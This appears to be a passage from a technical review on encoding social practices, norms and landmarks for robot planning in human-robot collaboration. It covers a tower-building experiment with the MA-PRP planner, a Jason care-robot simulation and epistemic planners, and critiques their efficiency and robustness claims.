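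Dignum also makes a technical slip by requiring the links for belief to be serial, symmetric and transitive. If a world $w$ has a link to $v$, symmetry gives a link from $v$ to $w$, and transitivity then gives one from $w$ to itself. Belief therefore obeys principle T and can never be false. This means that once step 4 holds, the children *will* get out, although Dignum stresses that participants are free to depart from a practice. Replacing "symmetric" with "Euclidean" gives the usual logic KD45 and removes the problem.

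The template is still useful because it replaces predicting people with noticing landmarks, which is often much easier. But Dignum's logic has no event models, so it can't derive common belief from who saw what. A modeller can establish common belief separately by choosing landmarks that everyone involved will see, as in the tower example, where a cube goes onto the pile in front of both partners, or by adding a remark where someone might miss a landmark.

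### What other structures fix

Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed many other ways to describe recurring behaviour. They differ mainly in how much they settle in advance.

| Structure | Fixed | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | Each permitted action or message and its place in the order | Only the choices written into it |
| Script | Roles, props, entry conditions and the usual sequence of scenes | Who fills the roles, and details such as what to order |
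| Convention | One pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation | Everything outside that pattern |
| Norm | What somebody in a role must or must not do under a condition | Everything the norm doesn't mention |
| Agent organisation | Roles and the results they have to deliver | How members achieve the results, and with which objects |
| Hierarchical task network | The permitted ways of breaking a task into smaller tasks | Which of them to use, and sometimes the order |
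| Social practice | Landmarks, their order and who is expected to act | The actions between landmarks |

Dignum points out that a practice whose plan pattern lists every action is a fixed protocol. Such a protocol may be enough for software agents built for one purpose in a stable environment. A plan pattern that leaves some actions open is more useful when conditions change or when a person takes part.

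Social practices differ less from scripts than Dignum suggests. *Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems* (2019) calls a practice "a kind of flexible script". *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) includes a restaurant script adapted from Schank and Abelson, who introduced the idea of scripts. It has roles, props, entry conditions, results and four scenes, which correspond closely to a practice's roles, resources, start condition, purpose and stages. Dignum adds norms, values and counts-as rules, and defines the end of each stage by what must be true rather than by a list of actions.

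Conventions and norms give people a stronger reason to comply than practices do. The philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a pattern for which it is common knowledge that everyone follows it, expects others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as they do. Someone who breaks a convention by walking on the wrong side of a busy pavement bumps into people, and someone who breaks a norm risks a reprimand or a fine. According to Mellema and colleagues, neither self-interest nor obligation holds people to a practice, and when one person departs from it, the others adapt or switch to another practice. A robot should therefore trust a prediction based on a practice less than one based on a convention, other things being equal.

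An agent organisation also has roles and an expected workflow, but somebody imposes it from above, whereas a practice grows out of repeated interactions. An organisation doesn't specify times, places or objects.

*Hierarchical task networks* are a standard planning method. The planner uses recipes written in advance to break a task such as "get the children to school" into smaller tasks, until only executable actions remain. The closest system Dignum discusses is Brahms, a language for simulating how people work, which also breaks activities into sub-activities. Dignum objects that Brahms mixes the conditions that make a plan relevant with those that make it possible. An example in 2APL, a language for programming agents, shows the problem. On frosty mornings, the first rule is to start the car from an external power supply and then load the children. The second rule is to load them and drive.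 If the cable won't attach, the agent falls back on the second rule and puts the children into a car that won't start. If the programmer restricts the second rule to mornings without frost, the agent has no plan left and stops.

A practice first uses the context to select a set of relevant plans, then checks each plan's preconditions. Dignum concedes that a programmer could get the same behaviour in 2APL. Practices add no expressive power, but they make the description tidier and perhaps deliberation faster. Their main advantage over task networks is that they allow any action that reaches the landmark, while a planner with fixed recipes can use only the recipes somebody wrote down.

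### Getting the template from the people who use it

The template has sixteen interlocking fields, which is a lot to fill in. Mellema and colleagues call practices perhaps the hardest kind of social rule to implement, partly because agents have to learn from experience how well a practice works. *Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems* uses only the parts that seemed central, because a complete account would have been far too long.

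Dignum argues from experience that practices are fairly simple to elicit, in reply to the objection that they are too complex to obtain for real systems. People know their practices and can describe the components easily and precisely when asked. Designers can also watch a practice, or reconstruct parts of it from an organisation's paperwork. Dignum cites no study for this and hadn't yet worked out a method.

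The best evidence for the reply comes from a much older study, in which Bower and colleagues asked 161 Stanford students to list about 20 actions that people generally perform in one of five situations, such as visiting a doctor or eating in a restaurant. The 33 students who described the restaurant mentioned 730 actions in total, and only four of these were mentioned by just one student. For the doctor, 36 of 528 were. The researchers also split each group in half and compared how often the halves mentioned each action, and found correlations between 0.80 and 0.88. The most frequent restaurant actions were being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving, which would make a reasonable set of landmarks. In a second experiment, 30 students marked where the parts of such stories ended, and they largely agreed.

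How much the answers agree depends on how the question is worded. The researchers first asked students for a "completely common, boring story", but the students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures, and their answers varied widely. The researchers got agreement by asking instead for a list of actions and specifying the first and last. Another limitation is that all the participants were students at one university.

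These lists cover roles, objects, actions and stages, but not values, norms or counts-as rules. Interviews may be better for identifying some of those. Martens (2012), in *Practice 'in Talk' and Talk 'as Practice'*, studied dish washing through interviews and kitchen cameras, and analysed in detail what two women said about it. Their talk revealed purposes, feelings and rules, but much less about the activity itself. One explanation, which Hitchings (2012) also considers, is that routines become unthinking bodily habits that are hard to put into words. This is less of a problem for writing a template than for sociology, because a plan pattern leaves out physical details such as how people hold the sponge, but it matters more for a robot that has to hand somebody a wet plate.

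Agreement on a list also doesn't show that people share a practice in the sense the logic needs. *Practice Theory* (Rouse, 2007) reports the social theorist Stephen Turner's objection that different unspoken assumptions can fit the same behaviour, so watching people act alike can't show that they understand it the same way. Rouse thinks practice theory survives this objection, but the objection still weakens Dignum's suggestion that practices can be obtained by observation. Two people may take turns at the tower for weeks, one because it is the rule and the other because it has been convenient, and they will disagree the first time a cube is out of reach.

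The same difficulty can arise among people who work together. *Querying Social Practices in Hospital Context* (Larsen, Dignum and colleagues, 2018) fills in the template for an emergency department, using its own scenario in which a patient with a severe headache needs a specialist's opinion. A junior doctor files a formal request and waits. A senior doctor phones a specialist, who comes at once and keeps a scheduled patient waiting. Both routes fit into one plan pattern, with a different strategy for each role. But in the scenario the junior doctor doesn't know that the informal route exists, so the pattern is not common belief in that department, even though it correctly describes what everyone does. A designer who interviewed only senior doctors would get a precise account of the practice, but a robot that relied on it would wrongly expect the junior doctor to phone a specialist.

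## Running the template in a standard planner

Dignum's logic describes a practice but doesn't compute what anyone in it should do. Miller and colleagues had tried to compute this four years earlier, in work for a 2018 workshop at the AI conference IJCAI. They rewrote parts of a social practice for the tower task as ordinary planning input and gave this input to MA-PRP, the planner that treats a partner's moves as possible outcomes of the robot's own moves.

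In 2015, Dignum and Dignum had proposed putting practices at the heart of an agent's deliberation, and not treating them as one more thing for practical planning to take care of. The experiment is more modest than that. The planner still does all the deliberating, and the practice only changes the costs and preconditions it works with. Most of a practice fits into a planning problem without any new machinery:

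| Part of the practice | At the tower | Natural place in the planning problem |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | A robot and a human | The set of agents |
| Resources and positions | Cubes, a triangle and a table, and where they are | Facts about the initial state |
| Possible actions | Pick up, stack, put on the table, give, stabilise the pile, request an action | Each agent's actions |
| Counts-as rule | Putting the triangle on a cube counts as ending the task | The goal |
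| Norms | Take turns; the human places the triangle | An added cost for breaking them |
| Plan pattern | Landmarks, such as "everything is unstacked" | Added preconditions |
| Promoted values | Politeness, achievement | None |

Only the norms and landmarks need a special encoding. The values are left out, because the planner would produce the same plans if turn-taking promoted achievement and finishing the tower promoted politeness.

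### Norms as an added cost

A *normative action* is an ordinary action with two additions, a condition $\varphi$ that the norm requires and a violation cost $\omega > 0$. Miller and colleagues replace each such action $a$ with one version that meets the norm and another that breaks it. Written out, the split is

$$
\begin{aligned}
pre(a_{norm}) &= pre(a) \cup \{\varphi\}, & cost(a_{norm}) &= cost(a),\\
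pre(a_{viol}) &= pre(a) \cup \{\neg\varphi\}, & cost(a_{viol}) &= cost(a) + \omega.
\end{aligned}
$$

Both versions change the table in the same way, so a planner that looks for the lowest-cost plan will follow the norm unless breaking it saves more than $\omega$.

Turn-taking needs a fact for whose turn it is, `(actor ?a)`, and facts that fix the order, `(next robot human)` and `(next human robot)`. In PDDL, with each action costing 1 and a violation costing 10, stacking could look like this:

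```
(:action stack-in-turn
  :parameters (?a ?b - agent ?x ?y - piece)
  :precondition (and (holding ?a ?x) (clear ?y)
                     (next ?a ?b) (actor ?a))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (not (clear ?y))
               (not (holding ?a ?x)) (hand-empty ?a)
               (not (actor ?a)) (actor ?b)
               (increase (total-cost) 1)))

(:action stack-out-of-turn
  :parameters (?a - agent ?x ?y - piece)
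  :precondition (and (holding ?a ?x) (clear ?y)
                     (not (actor ?a)))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (not (clear ?y))
               (not (holding ?a ?x)) (hand-empty ?a)
               (increase (total-cost) 11)))
```

The modeller has to decide which actions end a turn. In this fragment only stacking does, so a turn consists of picking up a piece and placing it. If every action ended a turn, the robot would pick up cube 1 and then have to wait for the human to act before putting it down.

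The other norm, which Miller and colleagues call the "finishing touch", has two parts: the piece is the last one, and the agent stacking it is the human. These have to form an "if... then". If the norm simply required both, stacking any of the four cubes would be a violation, since none of them is the last piece. The condition to add is

```
(or (not (top-piece ?x)) (human ?a))
```

Stacking is now subject to two norms. A modeller can combine them into one condition, but then breaking both carries the same penalty as breaking one. Penalising each norm separately requires four versions of the action, or $2^k$ versions for $k$ norms.

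The two norms can also conflict. Suppose the robot starts, because cube 1 is in front of it, and the agents alternate. The robot places cubes 1 and 3 and the human places 2 and 4, so the triangle comes up on the robot's turn although it belongs to the human. If a request also ends a turn, there are three ways to finish:

| Last steps | Cost |
|---|---|
| The robot asks the human to place the triangle; the human picks it up and stacks it | 3 |
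| The robot picks it up and stacks it | 2 + 10 |
| The human picks it up and stacks it out of turn | 2 + 10 |

The cheapest ending is also the one that most people would find natural, and nobody had to write a rule for it. More generally, if the cheapest plan that keeps the norms costs $C_{keep}$, and another plan costs $C_{break}$ before penalties and includes $v$ violations, the planner prefers to keep the norms when

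$$C_{keep} < C_{break} + v\,\omega.$$

Here any $\omega$ above 1 is enough. Even a very large $\omega$ differs from a ban, because the robot can still place the triangle and incur the penalty if the human leaves before the end. A planner without the violating action would then have no plan.

In Dignum's later definition, a norm can also specify what somebody who breaks it must do to make up for it, and it applies to an actor who *believes* that its condition holds. The 2018 encoding has no reparations and its conditions refer only to facts, so a human who wrongly thinks it is their turn incurs the same $\omega$ as one who knowingly pushes in.

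### Landmarks as a switch

For a landmark, the modeller sorts all the actions into three sets. $A_{pre}$ contains those allowed only before the landmark, $A_{post}$ those allowed only after it, and $A_{both}$ those allowed at any time. The translation adds a fact $\ell$, false at the start, that records whether the agents have reached the landmark:

$$
pre'(a) =
\begin{cases}
pre(a) \cup \{\neg\ell\} & \text{if } a \in A_{pre}\\
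pre(a) \cup \{\ell\} & \text{if } a \in A_{post}\\
pre(a) & \text{if } a \in A_{both}.
\end{cases}
$$

One new action, "assess", has the landmark condition as its precondition and makes $\ell$ true.

The example in the experiment is a habit of taking everything apart before building. Miller and colleagues describe it as the sort of simplification people make to spare themselves some planning. Taking a piece off another requires that `unstacked` is false. Picking a piece up from the table and stacking it require that `unstacked` is true. Putting a piece down on the table has to stay available throughout, or nobody could get rid of a piece they had just taken off. The new action might be

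```
(:action assess-unstacked
  :precondition (forall (?x - piece) (on-table ?x))
  :effect (unstacked))
```

The extra fact `unstacked` records that every piece was on the table at some point. The planner needs this record because a precondition of stacking that required every piece to be on the table would become false as soon as anybody picked up the first cube.

The assess action is not assigned to any agent, so in the model a landmark takes effect whether or not the robot and the human notice it. In Dignum's logic, participants can predict each other's next step only because they all know that a landmark has been reached. The encoding assumes this shared knowledge, which is the hardest part to guarantee at a real table.

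A landmark is also much stricter than a norm, because a forbidden action has no costlier version and nothing makes `unstacked` false again. After the landmark, nobody can take a piece off the pile. If the human puts cube 4 where cube 3 should go, the robot can see the mistake, but its model has no action to correct it. A collapse is less of a problem because the pieces end up on the table, where the agents can pick them up again. A modeller could avoid the dead end by moving "take a piece off another" into $A_{both}$, or by giving it a violating version with a cost. Either change would lose some of the simplification the landmark provides.

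### The experiment

Miller and colleagues ran MA-PRP on the tower task under three conditions and compared planning time, policy size and plan length. The first condition had turn-taking and the finishing touch, and the second added the rule to unstack everything first. The baseline had no social practice, and the robot planned for every contingency.

Turn-taking made planning faster, and unstacking simplified it too. Ignoring who can reach what, four cubes and a triangle that can only go on top can be arranged in 209 ways. At the landmark, every piece is directly on the table, so the planner always builds the tower from the same starting point. Piles can only shrink before the landmark and only grow after it, so the planner cannot return to an earlier arrangement within either stage.

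The price is longer plans. In the baseline and with turn-taking alone, the agents can leave pieces that are already in the right place. Suppose cube 2 already sits on cube 1, and the other three pieces are on the table. Finishing the tower takes six actions. If the agents have to unstack first, they take cube 2 off and put it down, assess the landmark, and then need eight actions to stack four pieces, which makes 11. In general, $m$ pieces that were already correctly stacked add

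$$4m + 1$$

actions: two to take each piece down, two to put it back, and one to assess. If nothing is stacked at the start, only the assessment is added. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about policy size, noting that the best solution is often to leave the blocks alone.

They argue that longer plans can be worth it because they follow familiar patterns, which should make the robot more acceptable to people. They did not test this, and named experiments with people as future work. Lohrmann, Stull and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Generating Pattern-Based Conventions for Predictable Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their system, PACT, orders a robot's tasks in patterns that people can recognise and predict. It significantly improved team dynamics and people's perceptions of the robot compared with plans that were optimal in the usual sense. It also did better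 than robots that followed unoptimised patterns. These results support the idea that people will accept a less efficient plan if they can follow it, but not the assumption that any familiar pattern will do. "Take everything apart first" is easy to predict, but a person may well be annoyed to see a robot dismantle half a correct tower.

### How much turn-taking can save

Miller and colleagues attribute the faster planning to having fewer choices. When it is always clear whose turn it is, the planner considers only one agent's actions at each step, rather than every agent's as it must when anyone can act at any time. This divides the number of choices at each step by the number of agents.

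The effect compounds over a plan. Take two agents with six possible actions each and eight steps to go. Without turns there are

$$12^8 = 429{,}981{,}696$$

sequences, and with turns there are

$$6^8 = 1{,}679{,}616.$$

The ratio is $2^8$, or 256. With three agents it would be $3^8$, or 6,561.

These figures include the robot's own choices, but a policy settles those in advance and only has to cover what the human might do. If the human acts on four of the eight steps, there are $6^4 = 1{,}296$ possible sequences of human actions. Without turns, the human could take one of six actions at each step or leave it to the robot, which gives $7^8$, or about 5.8 million sequences. The advantage of taking turns is even greater by this count.

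However, MA-PRP recognises situations it has already dealt with, so it doesn't work through sequences one by one. Suppose the table can be in $N$ different arrangements. Without turns, the planner has 12 actions to consider in each, or $12N$ in total. With turns, it has only six actions to consider in each situation, but it must also track whose turn it is, so there may be $2N$ situations. In the worst case, the total is therefore $2N \cdot 6 = 12N$, the same as without turns.

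The tower does better than the worst case. If every turn adds one piece and nobody passes, the height of the pile already determines whose turn it is, so there are no extra situations and the total falls to at most $6N$. Turn-taking also rules out some arrangements. For example, the agents cannot both hold a cube at once if only stacking ends a turn and the norm also applies to picking up. The saving therefore depends on the task. For the tower, it is probably larger than a factor of two and far smaller than 256.

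### What the cost encoding leaves undone

Miller and colleagues describe planning with normative actions as a standard cost-minimising problem, which is right for a classical planner that looks for the lowest-cost sequence of actions. MA-PRP doesn't compute optimal solutions, according to its designers, and its heuristic rates a partner's moves by how close they seem to bring the partner to the goal. At the end of the tower, the robot needs two steps to place the triangle and three to ask the human. A planner that prefers short plans and ignores cost will have the robot place the triangle, which breaks the norm.

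It is unclear what "cheapest" should mean for a policy. Unlike a sequence of actions, a policy has a cost that depends on how the human behaves. The planner could minimise the worst-case or the average cost, but either way someone has to decide whether the human's violations count against the robot. The robot can discourage violations, for example by keeping the triangle out of its own way and within the human's reach, but the human decides whether to commit them.

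The encoding also doesn't reduce the number of moves by itself. For any action in any situation, $\varphi$ either holds or doesn't, so exactly one of $a_{norm}$ and $a_{viol}$ is available. When MA-PRP lists what the human could do next, the list is therefore as long as it was before the actions were split. Out-of-turn moves are now penalized, but a policy that covers every move still has to cover them. The number of choices falls by a factor of $|Ag|$ only if the planner leaves the violations out.

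In its standard form, MA-PRP already makes the agents act in a fixed order, by adding a fact for the current agent to each action's preconditions. Its designers say the fixed order isn't strictly necessary, and an agent can pass if the modeller includes an action for doing nothing. So "anybody may act at any moment" describes either a modified planner or a task in which agents can pass freely. With the standard order and no passing, the baseline would have included turn-taking before anyone added the norm.

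The faster planning that Miller and colleagues report therefore most plausibly comes from treating turn-taking as a rule that nobody breaks, rather than as a norm that agents can break for a penalty. A modeller who wants the same benefit can remove out-of-turn actions from the partner's options, or have the planner consider them last, and use violation costs only with a planner that minimises cost.

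### How far the efficiency claim goes

The direction of the result is plausible because a planner with fewer possibilities to consider will usually finish sooner. Its practical importance is harder to judge because the baseline planned for every contingency, which takes the most computation. Muise and colleagues had already given MA-PRP an option that takes less, preparing only for the moves that best serve the partner's assumed goal. Comparing turn-taking with planning for the partner's best two or three moves would show what a shared template adds to an ordinary guess about the partner's goal.

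The tower may also be too small for the template to save much planning time. If the 2018 problems were about as hard as MA-PRP's Blocksworld problems, it saved only fractions of a second. Smaller policies are a better reason to use it. In MA-PRP's Blocksworld problems, policies that covered every move had from a few hundred to over a thousand rules, while those that covered only the most plausible move had roughly 25 to 110. A template can bring a policy down from the larger size towards the smaller, which matters if a person has to inspect it.

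Planners have also improved since then. *PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023) presents PR2, a successor to the FOND planners that MA-PRP was built on. PR2 clearly outperforms the four leading FOND planners in 17 of 18 benchmark domains, mainly thanks to a heuristic designed for actions with several outcomes. A faster planner makes the template less important for small tasks, but the search still grows with each additional step or agent, so templates should still help with larger ones. Before PR2 could be used here, it would need MA-PRP's ability to list a partner's moves.

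None of these comparisons includes the modeller's time. A person had to decide that "unstacked" was the landmark, sort the actions into three sets and rewrite their preconditions. Miller and colleagues list automatic translation of a practice into planner input as future work. An hour of modelling matters little if a robot builds the same tower every day, but it would take far more time than it saved if the robot had a new task every morning.

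### The claims about beliefs and robustness

Dignum later summarised the study as showing how a "standard Multi-Agent epistemic planner" can carry out social practices, and how these practices affect the efficiency of planning and the robustness of the plan. Two parts of that summary need correcting.

MA-PRP, the planner used in the 2018 experiment, is a FOND planner. The tower encoding describes only pieces, hands, turns and the landmark, not what the agents believe, so the experiment did not involve epistemic planning. A FOND planner can do epistemic planning if its input represents what the agents know, as it does in Engesser and Miller's later translation.

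The template reduced the number of moves the planner had to prepare for. It can't have reduced the number of beliefs to track, because none of the three conditions had any. The experiment is therefore not evidence for Dignum's argument that a shared practice spares its participants from working out what each thinks the others think, though that argument may be right.

Miller and colleagues conclude that plans based on practices are "more robust" because a robot with an explicit context can use it to recover from failures and unexpected events. But planning time, policy size and plan length don't measure whether a plan survives such events. A smaller policy may even be less robust. A policy that assumes the human will keep to the turns is smaller because it has no rules for a human who doesn't. MA-PRP's smallest Blocksworld policies, for instance, were also its least successful.

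A test of robustness would need partners who misbehave. *Key Elements for Human-Robot Joint Action*, by Clodic, Pacherie and colleagues, describes suitable ones for a similar stacking task. One partner does nothing, another stacks the blocks in the wrong order, and another removes a correctly placed block. Repeated simulations, like those MA-PRP's designers ran, would show how often each of the three conditions still produces a finished tower with these partners, and how long replanning takes when it doesn't. The partner who stacks in the wrong order would be especially informative, because the unstacking landmark, as encoded, leaves the robot no way to correct the mistake.

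### A sketch with beliefs included

The constraints could also go into a planning problem that does represent beliefs. One hypothetical design combines the 2018 encoding with the compilation of nested beliefs by Muise, Belle and colleagues (2021). Neither group has tested this combination.

The modeller would begin by deciding which of the template's facts everybody can be relied on to know. The modeller can mark these as always known in the compilation. For a fact such as "the practice is active", that amounts to the same assumption as Dignum's axiom. It is also very cheap. With two agents and beliefs up to depth 2, an ordinary fact takes

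$$2\,(1 + 4 + 16) = 42$$

literals, and an always-known fact takes at most two. At depth 3 the difference is 170 to two. A template with four facts of its own would add 168 literals at depth 2 if people might be wrong about them, and only eight if they can't be.

Marking everything as always known would bring back the problem at the start of the whole subject, a plan that fails because somebody missed something. Suppose the human turns away to fetch cube 4, and the robot places cube 3 in the meantime. It is now the human's turn, but the human still thinks the robot has to move, so both wait. With turns as an always-known fact, the planner can't represent this situation. If turns are an ordinary fact $t$ ("it is the human's turn"), the human's possible beliefs about it fit into the literals that the compilation allows:

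| The human's belief | Literals | What the planner expects |
|---|---|---|
| It is my turn | $B_h t$ | The human may stack at the normal cost |
| It is the robot's turn | $B_h\neg t$ | The human waits; stacking costs $\omega$ more |
| Unsure | $\Diamond_h t$ and $\Diamond_h\neg t$ | The human may do either; stacking costs a little more |

The norm now depends on what the human believes, as it does in Dignum's logic. A human who stacks out of turn by mistake no longer counts as breaking a rule, and the better response is to tell them about the mistake. The robot can also end the wait by saying "your turn", an action whose effect is $B_h t$. This effect must hold even if the human believed the opposite. The remark would be useless under the gossip benchmark's rule that listeners keep their earlier opinions.

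Landmarks would change in a similar way. The assess action would need a rule about who notices it, such as "an agent notices if that agent is watching". The human's actions after the landmark would then require both $unstacked$ and $B_h\,unstacked$. If the human was looking elsewhere when the last piece came down, the human would have no reason to start building, so the planner would add a remark or have the robot begin in plain view.

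If the plan is a fixed sequence of actions, the modeller can use a classical planner that minimises cost, and the violation costs will work as intended. For a policy, the planner could use beliefs to shorten the list of the human's likely moves. It would prepare first for moves that fit both the template and the human's beliefs, then for honest mistakes, and then for deliberate violations if time allows. Miller, Pearce and Sonenberg proposed this cautious order of search; here the template supplies the ranking.

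Such an encoding would also allow a comparison that wasn't possible in the 2018 study. The tower would need four versions, with and without the template, and with and without nested beliefs. If the template speeds up planning by about the same factor in both pairs, it is only limiting the partner's moves. If it helps much more when the planner has to track beliefs, it is also replacing some of the belief reasoning. The simulated human should sometimes look away in all four versions, because a template whose facts are always known will look most efficient when nobody misses anything.

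## When a partner departs from the template

A robot that relies on a shared template will eventually have a partner who skips a step or is busy with something else. Two quantities describe how well the robot handles this. *Coverage* is the share of the partner's behaviour for which the robot's policy already has a rule. *Recovery effort* is the planning time and extra actions the robot needs each time its policy has no rule.

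### Coverage and recovery cost

Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, wrote a control loop that makes both quantities easy to measure. The robot computes a policy for itself and its partners. After each action it perceives, it updates its model of the situation and does one of three things:

- If the policy gives the robot an action, it performs that action.
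- If the policy gives some agent an action in every situation that may be the actual one, the robot waits.
- Otherwise, it plans again from the present state.

To get the coverage, an experimenter counts how often the loop has to plan again. Timing what follows gives the recovery cost. Let $c$ be the probability that the policy covers any one move by the partner, $n$ the number of moves and $r$ the average recovery cost. If departures are independent of each other, the partner stays within the policy for the whole task with probability $c^n$, and the robot loses about

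$$n(1-c)\,r$$

per task. Suppose the human makes five moves. A large policy with $c=0.98$ and $r=60$ seconds gets through 90% of tasks without replanning and loses 6 seconds per task on average. A small policy with $c=0.90$ and $r=5$ seconds gets through only 59%, but loses 2.5 seconds. These numbers are invented, but they show why the size of a policy says little about robustness.

A template can improve one of the two measures while worsening the other. It shrinks the policy by leaving out moves that nobody expects, which lowers $c$. Its landmarks can lower $r$, because after a surprise the robot may only have to plan as far as the next landmark. With six possible actions at each step, planning two steps ahead means considering at most 36 sequences, against about 1.7 million for eight steps. But a landmark can make recovery impossible, as in the tower experiment, where it removed the only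 action that could have undone a mistake.

Idle partners distort the count because the loop has no time limit on waiting. A robot and a human could wait for each other forever, and the robot's coverage would look perfect. In their 2022 kitchen test, Favier and colleagues assumed a deadlock after at least four waiting or idle steps in a row. Any test of robustness needs a similar limit. It also needs a description of the partners, since a policy that covers every move of a cooperative adult may cover few of a child's.

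### How an agent carries out a practice

Stephen Cranefield and Frank Dignum, in *Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems*, worked out how an agent can follow a practice and drop it when it no longer applies. They used Jason, a programming language for agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A programmer gives a Jason agent a library of plans. When the agent acquires a goal, it picks a plan whose conditions hold and commits to it, and this commitment is an intention. Practices add a layer on top, which works as follows:

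1. **Recognise the practice.** The agent looks for practices whose conditions all hold. It keeps its current practice if that is still among them, and otherwise takes the first on the list.
2. **Suspend competing intentions.** If the agent already intends to achieve one of the practice's landmarks, it suspends that intention, so that it doesn't pursue the same goal in two ways at once. A temporary plan suspends any new intention of this kind.
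3. **Perform the expected action.** A landmark becomes active once all the landmarks before it are complete. If the practice assigns the agent an action there, the agent searches its own plans, and the plans for their subgoals, for one that reaches the landmark and includes that action. If it finds none, it performs the action by itself.
4. **Monitor the landmarks.** When the condition of an active landmark holds, the agent marks the landmark as complete and activates whatever comes next.
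5. **Fall back.** If the practice's conditions stop holding, the agent abandons the unfinished landmarks and resumes the intentions it had suspended.

A *meta-deliberation* plan, a plan for choosing which other plans to pursue, controls this process. It selects the practice, checks the landmarks, waits half a second and calls itself again.

Because of the search in the third step, a practice can leave out some actions. One of Cranefield and Dignum's practices includes the expectation that the robot will make coffee from a pod, but nothing about serving it. The robot's own plan for serving coffee has two steps, making it and bringing it to the patient. The search finds the pod machine among the ways to carry out the first step and selects it. The robot then brings the coffee to the patient because that is the next step in its plan.

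### The care robot's morning

The example comes from a simulation of a robot that looks after a disabled man who lives alone. The practice has four landmarks. First, the man is awake because the robot has opened the curtains. Then he has taken his pills and has his coffee, in either order. Finally, he is mentally stimulated because he and the robot have read the newspaper together.

Without the practice, the robot tries its plans in the order the programmer listed them. It talks to the patient, but he doesn't wake. It then shakes him, which wakes him in a bad mood, so it never tries the curtains. He reads for 40 time units in a good mood and 20 in a bad one, so the robot with the practice gets the longer reading session.

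This confirms that the mechanism runs. Cranefield and Dignum also present it as confirmation that the practice makes the interaction more successful, but they wrote the 40 and the 20 into the patient's program themselves, and moving the curtains to the top of the robot's list would also have kept him in a good mood. They left a comparison with agents that don't use practices to future work. The simulation also doesn't test robustness, because the simulated patient takes his pills and joins in the reading as expected.

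The code does indicate what would happen if he refused his pills. The newspaper has to wait until he has had both the pills and the coffee, and the robot has suspended its own intention to keep him stimulated, so nothing more happens until the practice expires at the end of the morning. The robot then returns to its ordinary plans, so the fallback works, but it takes a whole morning.

If the patient falls asleep again after waking, the robot doesn't react, because it stops monitoring a landmark once it is complete. The paper gives waking him again as an example of a strategy, but the practice in the simulation contains only conditions and landmarks, not strategies. The robot does stop reading the newspaper if the patient hasn't joined in after 20 time units.

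### Signs and repairs

A departure can have several causes, and the right response to one may be useless for another.

| Cause | Typical sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is following another practice | Several actions fit that practice better, and the next landmark gets no closer | Switch practice, or ask |
| The partner has broken a norm for a good reason | The move carries a penalty, but the goal is still within reach | Accept the new state and plan from there |
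| A resource is missing | An action is impossible although everybody is cooperating | Use something else with the same affordance |
| The supposed common belief is false | The partner waits on their own turn, repeats a finished step or reaches for the wrong place | Tell or show them, then replan |

The Jason agent can't switch to the partner's practice, because it chooses a practice by place, resources and time, not by what the partner is doing. If the patient gets up and starts laying the table for visitors, the robot carries on with the usual routine, because he is still at home, it is still morning and he still has a newspaper subscription.

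To notice the change, the robot has to estimate what its partner intends and update that estimate often. In a pilot with human participants, *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) compared versions of a robot, and the one that inferred its partner's hidden goal needed the fewest steps. But it updated its estimate only after every second trial, and people finished the task in 5.2 trials on average, so a typical task had only two updates. Someone who changed their mind after the second update would have finished before the robot could notice.

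People seem to expect this weakness. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) surveyed ten participants before they worked with a robot designed to handle changing intentions. They generally trusted a robot with simple tasks but were significantly less willing to collaborate with one, apparently because they doubted it could interpret their intentions. The sample was small, and the survey measured expectations, not the robot's performance.

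For norms, the repair depends on how the modeller encoded them. Suppose a doctor has told the patient to skip his pills today. In the Jason practice, "pills before newspaper" is a hard constraint, so the robot waits. If reading early carried a penalty instead, a planner that minimises total penalties would go ahead once the penalty for further waiting was larger. Some rules should stay hard constraints. For example, a robot that can hand out pills shouldn't be able to give a second dose by accepting a penalty.

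The care robot handles a missing resource badly. Coffee pods are among the conditions for the whole morning routine, so if they run out, the routine no longer applies. The robot can still make instant coffee from its ordinary plans, but it also goes back to shaking the patient awake. If the condition were "something that makes coffee", the routine would still apply. Cranefield and Dignum give similar examples of affordances, such as a mug that serves as a cup or a bed that serves as a chair, but their code doesn't use them. A substitute may also meet the physical need but not the social one. Cranefield and Dignum note that the patient might take weak coffee as a sign that the robot doesn't care about him.

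### Robots that track what a partner believes

Of the cases in the table, epistemic planning can help with the one in the last row. Bolander and colleagues give the example of a woman who asks a robot to help find her glasses. The robot plans to find them and then announce where they are. If she finds them first, a robot that carries on with its plan may tell her that her glasses are in her hands. A robot that takes her perspective can work out that she already knows where they are, so the goal is achieved and it doesn't need to tell her.

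The planner was run on Pepper, a humanoid robot, with two depth cameras to track people and objects. In one task, a human and the robot each looked for their own cube in four closed boxes, two within the human's reach and two within the robot's. The planner had the robot look into its two boxes and speak only if it found the human's cube. In another task, the human and the robot had to get past each other on a grid marked on the floor, each knowing only their own destination. The model allows only one action at a time, so lights on the robot signaled when the human should move.

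These were demonstrations, and Bolander and colleagues don't report how often people departed from the policy or how long the robot took to replan. They measured planning speed instead, and their planner was 19 times faster than Engesser and colleagues' earlier one on the largest grid problem that both solved. Speed matters for recovery because the partner has to wait while the robot replans during a task.

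The planner also represents only knowledge, so it can't plan for a human with a false belief. Other possible-worlds models can represent false beliefs. *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) had already described a humanoid robot that passed false-belief tasks involving people.

*Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) presents a planner that handles false beliefs. Like the 2022 version, it can use a remark to correct a false belief that affects the human's next step. If the false belief would arise because the human missed an action, the planner can instead delay that action until the human is there to see it. For example, when the human leaves the kitchen to fetch pasta, the robot can turn on the stove at once, since the human will be able to see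 that it is on, but wait to add the salt until the human returns.

A comparison of the new planner with the older one from the 2022 test used 512 generated problems in each of three domains. The new planner found a valid plan for all 1,536.

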